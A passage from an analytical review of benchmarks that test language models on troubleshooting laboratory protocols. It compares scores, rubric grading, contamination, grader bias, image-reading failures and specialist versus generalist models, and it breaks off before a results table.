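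*BenchBench-Protocol* (Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues, August 2026) contains 149 tasks based on differences between published protocols and the versions scientists changed during real work on Benchling, a laboratory software platform. It has no planted errors. At least two scientists with PhDs and three years' experience reviewed each task. Troubleshooting is the main purpose of 29 tasks, which give a failed or odd result and ask for the probable causes, along with either a fix or a test that would tell those causes apart.

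That is almost exactly what a stuck researcher needs. However, the answer key is based on what a scientist changed in the protocol. The reviewers judged the changes to be sound, but that doesn't prove that the old version caused the failure.

### Multiple choice, open answers and rubrics

The original ProtocolQA is multiple choice, which turns an open fault list into a closed one. The true cause is among the options, so the model only has to recognise it. Guessing helps too. If a model knows the answer to a share $p$ of the questions and guesses among $k$ options on the rest, its expected score is

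$$p + \frac{1-p}{k}$$

On a multiple-choice test with four options per question, a model that knows 40% of the answers and guesses the rest would score 55% on average. If it could also rule out two wrong options each time it guessed, it would average 70%. A multiple-choice score can therefore be far higher than the share of failures the model could diagnose without being shown the options.

OpenAI rewrote 108 of the ProtocolQA questions so that the model has to supply the fix itself. Open answers have a different weakness, because a model can list every cause it can generate in case one matches. GPT-4o did something like this with the poorly growing breast cancer cells. To prevent such lists, Laurent and colleagues tell the model to return only one important error. This makes marking easier, but it also rules out naming two likely causes and a test that separates them, which is a good reply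 to many real problems.

A rubric can reward that reply. It is a list of things that a good answer should contain, with a weight for each. In BenchBench-Protocol, a grader gives each item 0, 1 or 2 points. If item $k$ has weight $w_k$ and gets $s_k$ points, the score is

$$\frac{\sum_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k 2 w_k}$$

Suppose a rubric for the blank gel gives weight 5 to naming an inhibitor in the sample, 3 to proposing a run with control DNA added to the sample, and 2 to keeping some of the old template for comparison. An answer that only names the inhibitor earns half the credit, and so does an answer that never mentions inhibitors but includes the other two items. The second answer might be more useful, since the run would reveal the inhibitor anyway. A model that averages 59% has therefore earned 59% of the available credit, which is different from solving 59% of the problems.

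### Large models and human experts

The table gives recent scores of large commercial models on three of the tests with planted errors and open answers. The GPT-6 Astra figures come from OpenAI's September 2026 system card.

| Test | Questions | Model scores | 80th percentile of human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA, open answers | 108 | GPT-5.6 Sol 43.5%; GPT-6 Astra 41.4% (45.4%) | 54% (19 people) |
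| TroubleshootingBench | 156 | GPT-5.6 Sol 48.0%; GPT-6 Astra 48.4% (63.5%) | 36.4% (12 people) |
| ProtocolQA2, with tools | 125 | Gemini 3 Pro 61.6%; Claude Opus 4.6 58.4% | none reported |

OpenAI trains its models to refuse some biology requests that could have harmful uses, and these refusals lower their scores. The figures in brackets count every refusal as a correct answer, so they are upper limits. With refused questions excluded, GPT-6 Astra gets about 57% on TroubleshootingBench and 43% on ProtocolQA. A small local model that refuses less would have an advantage on these tests unrelated to its skill at diagnosis. That advantage still matters to a laboratory, because a refusal leaves its problem unsolved.

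Two of the tests have human scores. Strong experts beat the models on ProtocolQA, which uses common published protocols, but lose to them on TroubleshootingBench, which uses private ones. Most of the reversal comes from the drop in the expert score, which is almost 18 points lower on TroubleshootingBench than on ProtocolQA, while GPT-6 Astra's is 7 points higher. The private protocols come from virology, genetics, microbiology and protein engineering, so each expert probably met many procedures from outside their own specialty. A general model has been trained on text from all four fields, so if breadth helps, it should do well here.

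Different people took the two tests, and there were few of them. With 12 people, the 80th percentile is roughly the third-best score. The comparison also does not show that a model would beat someone who uses the protocol every week, who is the person a laboratory would normally ask.

Scores on these tests have also stopped rising. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored lower on TroubleshootingBench than the earlier GPT-5.5, and GPT-6 Astra is within half a point of Sol. The test has only 156 questions, so each score has a margin of error of about 8 points either way, and the order of these models means little. OpenAI suspects that the test may be approaching saturation, where it can no longer separate better models from worse ones.

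Test scores normally level off near 100%. If they level off near 50%, many of the questions models still miss probably have more than one reasonable answer or depend on details that no reader could infer. The models may instead have stopped improving at this kind of diagnosis. If large models have reached the test's effective ceiling, a small model could match their scores and still be worse at troubleshooting.

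ProtocolQA might have a similar problem. Its questions were written as multiple choice, and a question with one best option can have several good answers once the options are removed. Biologists wrote ProtocolQA2 for open answers from the start. That may be why Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 scored higher on it than newer models did on the rewritten ProtocolQA, even though ProtocolQA2 has more complex protocols.

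### Recognising the published version

Contamination, where a model's training data includes test material, is a particular risk for specialists. A developer tuning a model on laboratory procedures will naturally collect public protocols, and many test questions are based on the same ones. A model that has memorized the original 58°C can identify a planted 78°C as the error, even if it was never trained on the question itself. This would raise its test score but wouldn't help a researcher who had followed the protocol correctly and still got a blank gel.

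Web search can have the same effect. Edison Scientific's *ProtocolQA2*, a public leaderboard, scores models with and without tools such as search. Tools raised Gemini 3 Pro from 53.6% to 61.6% and Claude Opus 4.6 from 53.6% to 58.4%. Some of that gain may come from reading about mechanisms and some from finding the unaltered protocol. These runs date from January to March 2026, and current models would probably do better.

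In the overall table of Edison Scientific's *LABBench2*, GPT-5.2 ranks first, averaging 60.9% across all the biology tasks. Gemini 3 Pro ranks third at 56.4% but leads on ProtocolQA2. That lead could be luck, since ProtocolQA2 has 125 questions, but it suggests that a high average on biology tasks is an unreliable guide to which model is best at finding errors in protocols.

Of the tests with planted errors, TroubleshootingBench is the best protected against contamination, because its protocols are private and partly rewritten. It would therefore be the fairest place to compare a specialist with a generalist. But because it is private, outside developers of small models can't simply download it and report their scores.

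### Smaller models on the same tests

The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* gives BioLP-bench scores for four open models, none of them tuned for biology. One has close to 30 billion parameters. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | Parameters | BioLP-bench score |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 117 billion, about 5 billion active | 25.0% ± 3.1 |
| Code World Model | 32 billion | 17.7% ± 2.7 |
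| Llama 4 Maverick | about 400 billion, 17 billion active | 15.9% ± 2.6 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 480 billion in its largest version | 12.5% ± 2.3 |

Size doesn't explain this order. Code World Model, which Meta trained for programming, has less than a tenth of Llama 4 Maverick's parameters but did about as well. The top two models reason at length before answering, and the other two don't. Reasoning may matter more than size on this test, though four models from different developers aren't enough to establish that. All four scores are low, and all four models are from 2025.

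Biology-tuned models have had mixed results on BioProBench, a 2025 benchmark whose tasks include correcting errors in protocols and putting steps in order. In the benchmark's first comparison, small biology-specific models did worse than general ones. Thoth later beat GPT-5 at recognising errors, but it had trained on the benchmark's own examples. Neither result is a good measure of how specialisation affects diagnosis, because the first may reflect old base models and the second reflects practice on the test format.

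OpenAI's worst-case tuning of its open model gpt-oss in 2025 left it below the company's closed model o3 on biology tests.

BenchBench-Protocol allows a cleaner comparison by size because it includes three models from one family. OpenAI describes GPT-5.6 Sol as its flagship, Terra as a capable lower-cost model and Luna as the fastest and cheapest. OpenAI doesn't publish their parameter counts, and even Luna may have many more than 30 billion parameters. The table gives average rubric scores over all 149 tasks, and the best-of-ten column uses only the highest-scoring of ten answers to each task.

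| Model | One answer | Best of ten | Refused or misformatted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 59.2% | 75.3% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 47.1% | 57.5% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 45.7% | 62.8% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 45.3% | 57.7% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 41.3% | 52.7% | 0% |
| Inkling | 39.4% | 54.1% | 1.9% |
| Grok 4.5 | 38.9% | 53.3% | 0.7% |
| GLM 5.2 | 36.9% | 54.9% | 12.1% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 34.1% | 47.6% | 7.1% |

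Sol leads Luna by 5.8 points but trails Claude Opus 5 by about twice that, so the choice of developer mattered more than the choice of size within one family. Luna trailed Sol fairly evenly, by four to eight points in each of the six fields with at least ten tasks. Sivakumar and colleagues conclude that current models differ in overall performance, not in which areas of laboratory work suit them. A good specialist should break that pattern by doing unusually well in one field, but all nine models tested here are generalists.

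Results on troubleshooting are less encouraging than the overall averages. Sivakumar and colleagues found that models were comparatively good at reasoning from experimental evidence to a conclusion, but worse when a task needed tacit knowledge or a sense of which approach an expert would consider most likely or best. This may explain their weaker results on troubleshooting and on adapting protocols. In terms of Bayes' rule, the models may be better at updating than at setting priors. A record of one field's failures could supply those priors, so the finding gives some support for using domain data, even though it comes from large models.

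A difference as small as the one between Sol and Luna would be hard to detect with only 29 troubleshooting tasks. For the fields with a similar number of tasks (24 to 27), the 95% intervals around the GPT-5.6 scores extend four to seven points either way.

In *Can LLMs work in the wet lab?*, Singhal describes typical mistakes on these tasks. Models treated a sample as pure despite visible evidence that it wasn't, accepted a measurement without considering calibration, and missed small changes in physical technique that can ruin an experiment. Singhal argues that models need to learn from the messy outcomes of real experiments, not only from the clean results in papers. Benchling, which Singhal co-founded, has a commercial interest in that conclusion because it is building such tasks and offers to help companies evaluate and improve their AI. The conclusion also fits the experience of the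 physicists who could not build a working laser from articles.

### Several answers and one grader

The best of five answers from Luna, the cheaper model, scores 49.8%, higher than Sol's single answer. For a laboratory, five answers from a cheap local model may cost less than one from a large commercial model. But the published score depends on using the rubric to pick the best answer, and a researcher has no rubric. If the five answers name five different causes, someone still has to decide which to test first, and a poor choice can waste days.

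Varied answers are useful when the possible faults are not limited to a fixed list. Kimi K3 scores slightly below Sol with one answer and well above it with ten, because its answers vary more and include both weaker and more complete ones. A researcher who has already checked every obvious cause might prefer the more varied model, while someone with a routine failure would probably prefer the consistent one.

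The last column of the table matters because a refused or misformatted answer scores zero. If GLM 5.2's unusable answers had matched the average of its usable ones, it would have scored about 42%, ahead of Luna. On the same assumption, Kimi K3 would have scored about 47.7%, slightly ahead of Sol. Small specialists are especially likely to lose points this way, as Fesser and colleagues' RNA model did with its unreadable answers. A test that scores unreadable answers as wrong doesn't separate formatting failures from incorrect answers, and formatting failures are much easier to fix.

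In most of these tests, another language model marks the answers because experts take a long time to read open answers. In BenchBench-Protocol the grader was Terra, one of the nine models under test. Sivakumar and colleagues had Opus 5 re-mark 20 tasks. The two graders gave the same mark 81.2% of the time and almost never differed by more than one level. Opus 5's marks were higher, raising its own score by 10.6 points and the scores of the other eight models by about 5 on average. The larger increase for Opus 5 may reflect bias towards its own answers, or Terra may be too strict with the best answers. Opus 5 came first under both graders, and Sol's lead over Luna on those tasks was 5 points under Terra and 7 under Opus 5.

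Graders can also refuse to score an answer. In UK Government BEIS's *LABBench2*, which re-ran the test on GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 marked the answers and left two of the 125 from ProtocolQA2 unscored. The larger risk for small models is that a grader rewards polish. Doll and colleagues found that medical tuning improved how a model's answers sounded before it improved their accuracy, so a grader that judged overall quality could mistake better wording for better accuracy. A rubric with specific items gives some protection against this.

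Sivakumar and colleagues did not give their tasks to human scientists. Their reviewers confirmed that the tasks were answerable, but we don't know whether a good scientist would cover more or less of the rubric in one reply than the best model, which scored 59.2%. The researchers also chose difficult tasks, so the scores may understate how well models handle the routine adjustments that make up most laboratory work.

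All these tests allow only a single reply. A colleague who hears about a blank gel will ask whether the ladder was visible and whether anything has changed since the last good run, but a model under test has to guess or cover several possibilities. This probably lowers the scores of models that are good at asking questions and raises the scores of those with good priors, which would give specialists an advantage. Sivakumar and colleagues expect that scores might rise if models could ask for clarification.

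### A specialist built on a large model

Most comparisons of specialists and generalists mix the effects of specialisation with those of size, because the specialist is small and the generalist is large. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes an exception. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 is GPT-5.5, a large general model, with further training on life-science data. The two models are presumably the same size, so differences between them come from the additional training.

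OpenAI compared a specialist model with GPT-5.5 on Labwork Bench, a private test of whether a model can connect changes in real laboratory protocols with their effects on the result. The tasks range from troubleshooting to optimisation. The specialist scored 63.2% and GPT-5.5 scored 55.8%, and the specialist used fewer tokens. The 7.4-point gain is about a sixth of what GPT-5.5 missed. Domain training can still help a model already trained on most of the public literature.

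Fewer refusals probably account for some of the 7.4-point gain, but it would be surprising if they accounted for all of it. GPT-5.5 sometimes refuses sophisticated biology questions, and OpenAI trained GPT-Rosalind-5.5 not to. To explain the whole gain, GPT-5.5 would have had to refuse about 12% of the questions, since 55.8 divided by 0.88 is about 63. For comparison, GPT-6 Astra, which refuses more than earlier models on some biology tests, refused about 4% of ProtocolQA and 15% of TroubleshootingBench.

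OpenAI designed both the model and the test, and it included Labwork Bench among the tasks the model was meant to improve on. The test data is private, so the model can't simply have memorised it, but its training may still have resembled the test in style, as Thoth's did.

The specialist matched or beat GPT-5.5 on every biology test in OpenAI's risk assessment, including ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench, except a set of virology troubleshooting questions. OpenAI notes that it had not trained the model specifically on virology. Even at this size, then, training across the life sciences did not improve troubleshooting in a neighbouring field that was not specifically covered. GPT-5.5 Pro, a version of GPT-5.5 with roughly ten times the computing power per answer, did better than the specialist on the virology questions, which suggests that extra reasoning can partly replace specialist training.

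OpenAI describes the specialist's abilities outside biology as comparable to those of GPT-5.5 but gives no scores for them. If that is right, the large model did not have the losses that Wang and colleagues measured in models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. Its size may be one reason. OpenAI may also have mixed general material into the training, which a small developer could do too.

Specialisation added 7.4 points at one model size, and moving from Luna to Sol added 5.8 points without specialisation. These gains come from different tests with different marking, so they don't show whether a specialised Luna would catch up with Sol. A small model might gain more from domain data because it starts with less domain knowledge, as the 8-billion-parameter specialists did on their own tasks. It might equally gain less on diagnosis if it can't reason well enough to use what it has learned.

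### Comparing a small model with its own base

The most useful experiment would give the same diagnosis questions to a small model before and after domain training. None of the published results described above for ProtocolQA, ProtocolQA2, BioLP-bench, TroubleshootingBench or BenchBench-Protocol includes this comparison. GPT-5.5 and GPT-Rosalind-5.5 are a before-and-after pair, but both are large models.

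The two most relevant earlier results suggest that tuning on domain data helps, but neither isolates the ability to find a cause. Thoth clearly beat its untuned base model on troubleshooting questions, but those scores measure agreement with a written remedy. The Llama model that Qu and colleagues tuned on CRISPR forum threads beat its own base model on questions from real research, but not all of those questions were about failures.

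The experiment would not need a large test. Suppose both versions answer the 156 questions of TroubleshootingBench. Let $b$ be the number that only the tuned model gets right and $c$ the number that only the base model gets right. The questions on which they agree give no information about which is better, so the usual check is

$$z = \frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}$$

and a value above about 2 is unlikely to be chance. If the base solves 31 questions and the tuned model gains 26 and loses 10, it solves 47. That is a rise from 20% to 30%, and $z$ is 2.7. If it gains only 18 and loses 10, the rise is 5 points and $z$ is 1.5, which could easily be luck. The real test would be slightly less sensitive than this, because the questions come in threes from the same protocol.

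The lost questions matter as much as the total. If all 10 involved arithmetic or a fault outside the training field, the laboratory would know what the tuning had damaged. Asking every question a second time without the description of the failed result would also help. A model that reasons from the symptom should do clearly worse without it, while one that only detects the odd step in a protocol would score about the same both times.

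## Reading gels, plots and microscope images

Most written troubleshooting tests describe the failed result in words, such as "the ladder is visible but the sample lanes are empty". At the bench, the result is usually a photograph, a curve on a screen or a view down a microscope, and someone has to interpret it before describing it. A small model may be at a disadvantage if it has to do this itself. The smallest Gemma 4 scores far below the largest on the college-level picture questions in Google DeepMind's model card. But reading a result involves three tasks that need different abilities: recognising what is in the image, measuring something in it, and inferring what went wrong.

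### One gel, three tasks

Recognition on a PCR gel means noticing that one lane has a clean band, another has a smear and another has nothing. Each pattern suggests different causes.

| Pattern in the sample lane | What it suggests | Easy mistake |
|---|---|---|
| No band | Too much or too little template, or an absent or expired ingredient | Missing a very faint band |
| Smear | Wrong annealing temperature or mismatched primers | Reporting it as "no band" |
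| Band of the wrong size | The primers bound somewhere else, or the sample has a longer or shorter version of the gene | Judging the size by eye |
| Faint band near the bottom | The primers copied each other instead of the template | Taking it for a short product |

The causes of missing bands and smears come from the yeast-editing protocol, and the rest is general laboratory knowledge.

Measurement matters most for a band of the wrong size. Short fragments travel further through a gel than long ones, and between two neighbouring ladder bands the logarithm of the length falls roughly in a straight line with distance. If ladder fragments of lengths $L_1$ and $L_2$ have travelled distances $d_1$ and $d_2$, a band at distance $d$ has length

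$$L = L_1\left(\frac{L_2}{L_1}\right)^{(d-d_1)/(d_2-d_1)}$$

If the 1,000-letter ladder band is at 30 millimetres and the 500-letter band is at 40, a sample band at 35 millimetres is about 707 letters long, and one at 34 is about 758. If the worker expects 700 letters, misreading the position by one millimetre makes a successful PCR look like a failure.

Inference also requires knowing which experiment produced the image. *BioEVAL* (Ye, Chandran Suja and colleagues, 2026) includes a question about a gel from a protein purification. On such a gel, a lane full of small fragments suggests that the protein broke down, and a blank lane suggests that it never came off the purification column. Neither explanation applies to a PCR gel, though photographs of the two can look much alike.

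Models can be good at one of these tasks and poor at another. *A Pathway to General-Purpose Scientific AI* (D'Souza, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier tests of models on scientific figures. In chemistry and materials science, models recognised laboratory equipment and read single values well, but did much worse when they had to reason about positions or combine several steps. On crowded scatter plots, they could identify the axes and the overall trend but still omit or invent data points.

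### Where large models misread images

Even the largest models are poor at reading the images that laboratories produce. *VIALS* (Lau, Udumulla and colleagues, 2026) tested ten general models on 161 questions about images of the kind biotechnology companies use, including gels, cell counts, maps of circular DNA and flow cytometry plots, which show measurements of thousands of individual cells. The images were unpublished data, figures from open-access papers or realistic images made with scientific software. Thirty-one specialists wrote and reviewed the questions, keeping only those whose answers experts agreed on. Each model tried every question three times and had to write a short answer, with no options to choose from.

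The two best models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.7 Flash, averaged 26.5%. No model answered even 17% of the questions correctly on all three attempts. The best score was 30.4% on gels and blots (a related way of showing proteins as bands) and 21.7% on counting cells.

Lau and colleagues used a language model to sort the failures by main cause. The ranges below cover all ten models, and the gel examples are illustrations.

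| Type of error | Share of a model's failures | What it might look like on a gel |
|---|---|---|
| Miscounting or mismeasuring | 28–42% | Counting four bands where there are five |
| Reading the wrong value or feature | 13–26% | Taking the size from the neighbouring lane |
| Overlooking visible evidence | 12–21% | Missing a faint second band |
| Misunderstanding the type of image | 14–22% | Assuming that longer fragments travel further |
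| Wrong calculation from correct readings | 4–11% | Confusing a ratio with its inverse |
| Misapplying a scientific principle | 2–6% | Treating a brighter band as a longer fragment |
| Inventing a finding | 0–4% | Reporting a band in an empty lane |

Between 83% and 93% of each model's failures came from misreading the image, and few came from misapplied science, so more general knowledge of biology would probably not help much. Such knowledge can even cause errors. When asked which features on a DNA map were at least 600 letters long, one model relied on a feature's typical length instead of measuring it on the map. A specialist model that has learned hundreds of typical values could easily make the same mistake, which matters in troubleshooting because an unusual value is often the clue to what went wrong.

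Tools recovered much of the loss for some models. Lau and colleagues let seven of the models write and run code to crop, enlarge and measure the images. Claude Opus 5 rose from 24.4% to 65.8%, while Gemini 3.7 Flash reached 60.7% and Kimi K3 64.2%. These runs used 10 to 432 times as many tokens as direct answers. GLM-4.6V, the weakest of the seven without tools, fell from 10.8% to 7.0%. A small model may likewise gain nothing from tools if it can't write the code or keep track of what it has measured, although a laboratory could give it a ready-made measuring program.

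The models were also usually wrong when they reported high confidence. In a separate run, Lau and colleagues had them rate their confidence from 1 to 5, and no model was right on more than about 30% of the answers it rated 4 or 5.

Some of the questions require more precision than troubleshooting usually does. In one, four of the ten models judged two protein bands equal when one was 5% stronger, a difference that wouldn't matter to someone looking for a missing band. The test also doesn't cover diagnosis, since no question is about what to change in the next experiment. All ten models are general-purpose, so the results show that large models read these images badly but not whether small or specialised ones do worse.

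### Tests that combine images with diagnosis

*LifeSciBench*, OpenAI's test of life-science work, allows a rough comparison between a specialist and a generalist model on tasks with and without files. Liu, Ho and colleagues collected its 750 tasks from 173 scientists with PhDs and industry experience. An answer passes if it earns at least 70% of the points in the task's rubric. GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's large life-science specialist, had the best results.

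| Model | Text-only tasks passed | Tasks with files or links passed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Rosalind | 45.1% | 28.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 29.9% | 21.9% |
| Specialist's lead | 15.2 points | 6.2 points |

The drop from 45.1% to 28.1% doesn't measure the effect of images, because the two columns contain different tasks. Many of the files are spreadsheets, documents, gene sequences or molecular structures, and tasks with large data files are probably harder for other reasons too. To isolate the difficulty of reading images, someone would have to give a model the same task twice, once with the photograph and once with an expert's description of it.

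The specialist's lead is more informative, because both models did the same tasks within each column. The lead was more than twice as large on text tasks as on tasks with files, so domain training seems to have improved scientific judgement more than the handling of raw evidence. Liu and colleagues found the largest gains in explaining mechanisms, designing experiments and criticising results. However, GPT-Rosalind may have started from a different base model, so domain training may not account for the whole lead.

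OpenAI's later specialist model, GPT-Rosalind-5.5, fits this pattern. It matched or beat GPT-5.5 on ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench, which consist of written protocols, but did worse on the virology troubleshooting questions. OpenAI describes those questions as multimodal, meaning they include images as well as text. The model also had no specific training in virology. Either factor could explain the result, and the published comparison can't separate them.

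Large models look much better on the full Virology Capabilities Test, although most of its questions include an image. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%, about twice the virologists' average of 22.1%. In April 2026, SecureBio tested a pre-release version of GPT-5.5, which scored 52.0% and outperformed every expert who had taken the test. Only one earlier model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had outperformed every expert.

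These scores are hard to reconcile with 26.5% on VIALS if both tests measure how well a model reads images. One likely reason for the difference is that the virology test is multiple-response. A model has to select every correct statement from a list, and the statements indicate what to look for in the picture. Another likely reason is that the questions are about practical laboratory problems, where knowledge can make up for misreading the image. D'Souza and colleagues describe a test based on scientific journal covers in which models relied heavily on the accompanying text and did worse without it. If the same is true of the virology questions, a text-only model could do better on them than the number of images suggests. Running a model on the illustrated questions with the pictures removed would show whether it does.

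### Small vision models before and after tuning

Microscopy has the clearest evidence for narrow training. In *MicroCLIP*, Ruan, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained a model of only 150 million parameters to recognise which part of a cell is glowing in a fluorescence image and which cell line (a laboratory strain of cells) the image shows. They started from DFN2B-CLIP, an openly released general model, and trained it on about 2.5 million microscope images, which took 55 hours on eight graphics cards.

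MicroCLIP doesn't write answers. One network turns the image into a list of numbers, $\mathbf{v}$, and another turns each candidate caption $k$ into a list of the same length, $\mathbf{u}_k$. Training pulls matching images and captions together and pushes mismatched ones apart. To classify an image, the model picks the caption whose list is most similar:

$$\hat{k} = \arg\max_k \; \mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{u}_k$$

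Because the starting model is public, the researchers could test it before and after training. The table gives the percentage of images that each version classified correctly.

| Test images | Categories | Guessing | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New images of familiar combinations | 59 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 98.5 |
| New combinations of familiar structures and cell lines | 64 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 67.7 |
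| Unfamiliar cell lines | 59 | 1.7 | 4.3 | 34.1 |
| Unfamiliar structure labels | 54 | 1.9 | 0.8 | 46.1 |
| Images from an outside collection | 13 | 7.7 | 16.5 | 36.5 |

The untuned model did little better than guessing, so nearly all of this ability came from training. The gain carries over to unfamiliar material but is much smaller there, as it was for Fesser and colleagues' specialist models. More training images did not fix this. Training on all the images instead of a quarter of them raised accuracy on new combinations from 60% to 67% but lowered it on the outside collection from 41% to 37%.

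Ruan and colleagues also made a small comparison between MicroCLIP, which runs on almost any computer, and GPT-6, one of the largest general models. Choosing among ten candidates, GPT-6 identified 12 of 30 images of familiar combinations and 10 of 30 images of new ones. MicroCLIP did much better, identifying 30 and 27, but it had the advantage of having learned from captions in the same form as the candidates. They also warn that a single image may not always contain enough information to identify the cell line.

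MicroCLIP can't explain what it recognises, so a model that describes cells in words comes closer to a laboratory assistant. Van Logtestijn and Manescu (2026) aimed to build such a model in *HemBLIP*. They tuned BLIP, a general captioning model, on about 14,000 images of healthy and leukaemic white blood cells, paired with descriptions based on experts' labels. For comparison, they tuned MedGEMMA-4B, an open medical model with 4 billion parameters, on the same data using low-rank adapters. A program then searched the models' descriptions for features such as the shape of the nucleus and checked them against the experts' labels. The table shows MedGEMMA's accuracy in percent, first on images like those in the training data and then on 507 images from other sources.

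| Feature described | Similar images, before | Similar images, after | Outside images, before | Outside images, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell type | 14.7 | 57.7 | 7.9 | 22.5 |
| Diagnosis | 17.0 | 54.1 | 21.7 | 41.0 |
| Cell size | 32.3 | 81.2 | 19.9 | 31.2 |
| Amount of cytoplasm | 26.7 | 57.4 | 0.0 | 36.0 |
| Overall shape | 61.8 | 75.8 | 15.0 | 17.8 |
| Texture of the nucleus | 51.9 | 59.3 | 42.6 | 31.4 |
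| Shape of the nucleus | 56.6 | 64.2 | 65.7 | 12.1 |

Tuning improved accuracy on all seven features for images similar to the training images. On outside images it improved accuracy on five, but accuracy on the shape of the nucleus fell from 66% to 12%. Both tuned versions of HemBLIP also scored below 15% on that feature, so the cause is probably the training images rather than one model's design. If a laboratory changed its stain or camera, a model that had worked well before could give confident but wrong descriptions of the shape.

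Some of the improvement is in vocabulary. The scoring program looked for particular terms, so an untuned model that described a cell correctly in other words got no credit. Van Logtestijn and Manescu also trained a simple classifier on the features that BLIP's image network extracts from a picture. The classifier identified the type of leukaemia in 81% of similar images with the untuned network and 85% with the tuned one. The untuned model had therefore already learned most of the visual differences between the leukaemias, and much of what it lacked was the ability to connect them with haematologists' terms. Tuning made a bigger difference to recognising cell types in outside images, where accuracy rose from 15% to 33%.

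HemBLIP with adapters beat the tuned MedGEMMA on six of the seven features in similar images, although MedGEMMA had started with medical training. The 14,000 relevant images seem to have mattered more than that broader training.

BioEVAL's pilot set has ten multiple-choice questions about experimental images such as gels, growth curves and cell cultures. Qwen-3.5-9B, a small untuned model with 9 billion parameters, got eight right, tying Gemini 2.5 Pro and others for the top score. With only ten questions, a score of 80% is compatible with a true accuracy from about 44% to 97%. Ye and colleagues caution against using the pilot set to rank models, and even a model with 0.8 billion parameters matched or beat several larger ones. The result justifies a larger test, but it is weak evidence that small models interpret these images as well as large ones.

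### Describing the image in words

A small text-only model can work from a researcher's description of a gel. For some results, this loses almost nothing. For example, "a single clean band at 700 base pairs, as expected" contains nearly everything a PCR user wants from the photograph. Many instruments also export their readings as numbers, which any language model can take in as text.

The loss is greater when the person doesn't notice a detail or doesn't think it worth mentioning. In the earlier example of a blank gel, the visible ladder and working control left a 56% probability of a bad template and a 42% probability of a wrong annealing temperature. Suppose the lane contains a faint smear, which appears in 60% of temperature failures and 10% of template failures. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a wrong temperature is then 82%. If the researcher reports an empty lane, the model treats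 the smear as absent and puts that probability at 25%.

At 25%, the ordering rule puts the three-hour fresh template before the two-hour temperature gradient. Since the true figure is 82%, that order takes 4.6 hours on average, compared with 2.5 hours for running the gradient first, so the one missing word adds about two hours. A text-only model could prevent this with a question about whether there is any glow in the lane, but it would have to identify that detail as relevant.

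A fluent description can also leave out what distinguishes one image from another. In an example from Ruan and colleagues, GPT-6 described a microscope image as diffuse, finely granular fluorescence in densely packed cells, then named the wrong part of the cell and the wrong cell line. The description was reasonable but would fit many kinds of cell, so a second model given only that text would have had little chance of correcting the mistake.

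The same researchers come close to measuring how much a description preserves. They took 1,000 new images, each with a detailed caption, and had MicroCLIP match each caption to its image. It chose correctly 63% of the time, while the general image models they tested all scored below 1%. A careful description can therefore identify one image among 1,000, at least for a model trained on such pairs. But the figure probably overstates how much descriptions preserve in general. A large model wrote the captions from the images and their correct categories, which could have influenced its wording, and a tired researcher is unlikely to write as much. A description that identifies an image may also omit the detail that explains a failure.

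A more direct test would use photographs of failed gels with known causes. Several researchers would describe each gel without knowing the cause, and the same model would diagnose it from the photograph, from each description, and from both together. How much the model's accuracy varied between researchers' descriptions would be as interesting as its average accuracy, because novices are most likely to need help and probably least likely to mention the right detail.

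### What narrow training improves

Narrow training clearly helps with recognition. The largest gains are on images that resemble the training data, which suits a laboratory that photographs its gels with the same camera every day. Unusual images are still a problem, and failed experiments produce many of them. MicroCLIP can only match an image to one of the captions it is given, so if none of them mentions condensation on the camera window, the match will be wrong. A laboratory could reduce this risk by including spoiled images in the training set and adding a "none of these" option, though it could not anticipate every kind of fault.

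The strongest evidence on measurement favours giving models tools. Lau and colleagues found gains from letting models crop images and measure them, without further training. Neither MicroCLIP nor HemBLIP had to measure a band or count colonies on a plate, so their success is weak evidence about measurement. Ordinary image-analysis software can already report each band's position and brightness, and a small model given those numbers doesn't have to estimate them from the picture.

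The evidence is weakest for inference. GPT-Rosalind's results suggest that domain training improves scientific judgement, but the model is large and its advantage was smaller on tasks with files. D'Souza and colleagues note that models adapted to a field's images can still invent visual details or fail on questions that take several steps. Even a perfect reading of the image may not identify the cause, since a bad template, a wrong annealing temperature and an inhibitor in the sample can all leave the same blank lane. The troubleshooter has to run another experiment to tell them apart.

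## Finding a cause through a series of experiments

A troubleshooter who runs one experiment after another has to remember each result and work out what the results mean together. People who favour large models doubt that a small one can do this. The record may grow too long for a small model to search, or the model may find the right entries but reason badly about them. A laboratory can shorten the record by putting the results in a table, but it can do little about weak reasoning except choose or train a better model.

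The most detailed evidence comes from large models, which also struggle to find a cause through a series of experiments. *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (Gogleva, Charman and colleagues, November 2026) tested seven general models on faults they could find only by experiment.

### Repairs without a diagnosis

The test uses imaginary organisms generated by a computer program. Each has 20 genes that raise or lower one another's activity, three external signals that act on the genes, and three measurable traits. The activity of gene $i$ is a number $s_i$ between 0 and 1, which the program recalculates until it settles:

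$$s_i \leftarrow \sigma\left(\beta\left(\sum_j w_{ij}s_j + c_i + b_i\right)\right) + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $w_{ij}$ is the effect of gene $j$ on gene $i$, $c_i$ is the effect of the signals, $b_i$ is the gene's own tendency to be active, and $\varepsilon_i$ is a little noise. The function $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ sets how abruptly a gene switches. The model under test has no access to any of this and can only raise, lower or block genes, switch on signals, and read the traits.

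The program then introduces one fault, either a gene stuck at high or low activity or a signal that never switches off. The model has 31 experiments, enough to disturb every gene once with a few left over. It must identify the faulty part and how it is failing before it may try a repair, so it can't find the fault by trying repairs until one works. The gene names are invented, so the model can't look anything up. The same group had already compared invented names with real human gene names and found no effect on performance.

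The table gives average scores in percent on 20 organisms of medium difficulty. A diagnosis earns half credit if it names the right part but the wrong kind of fault.

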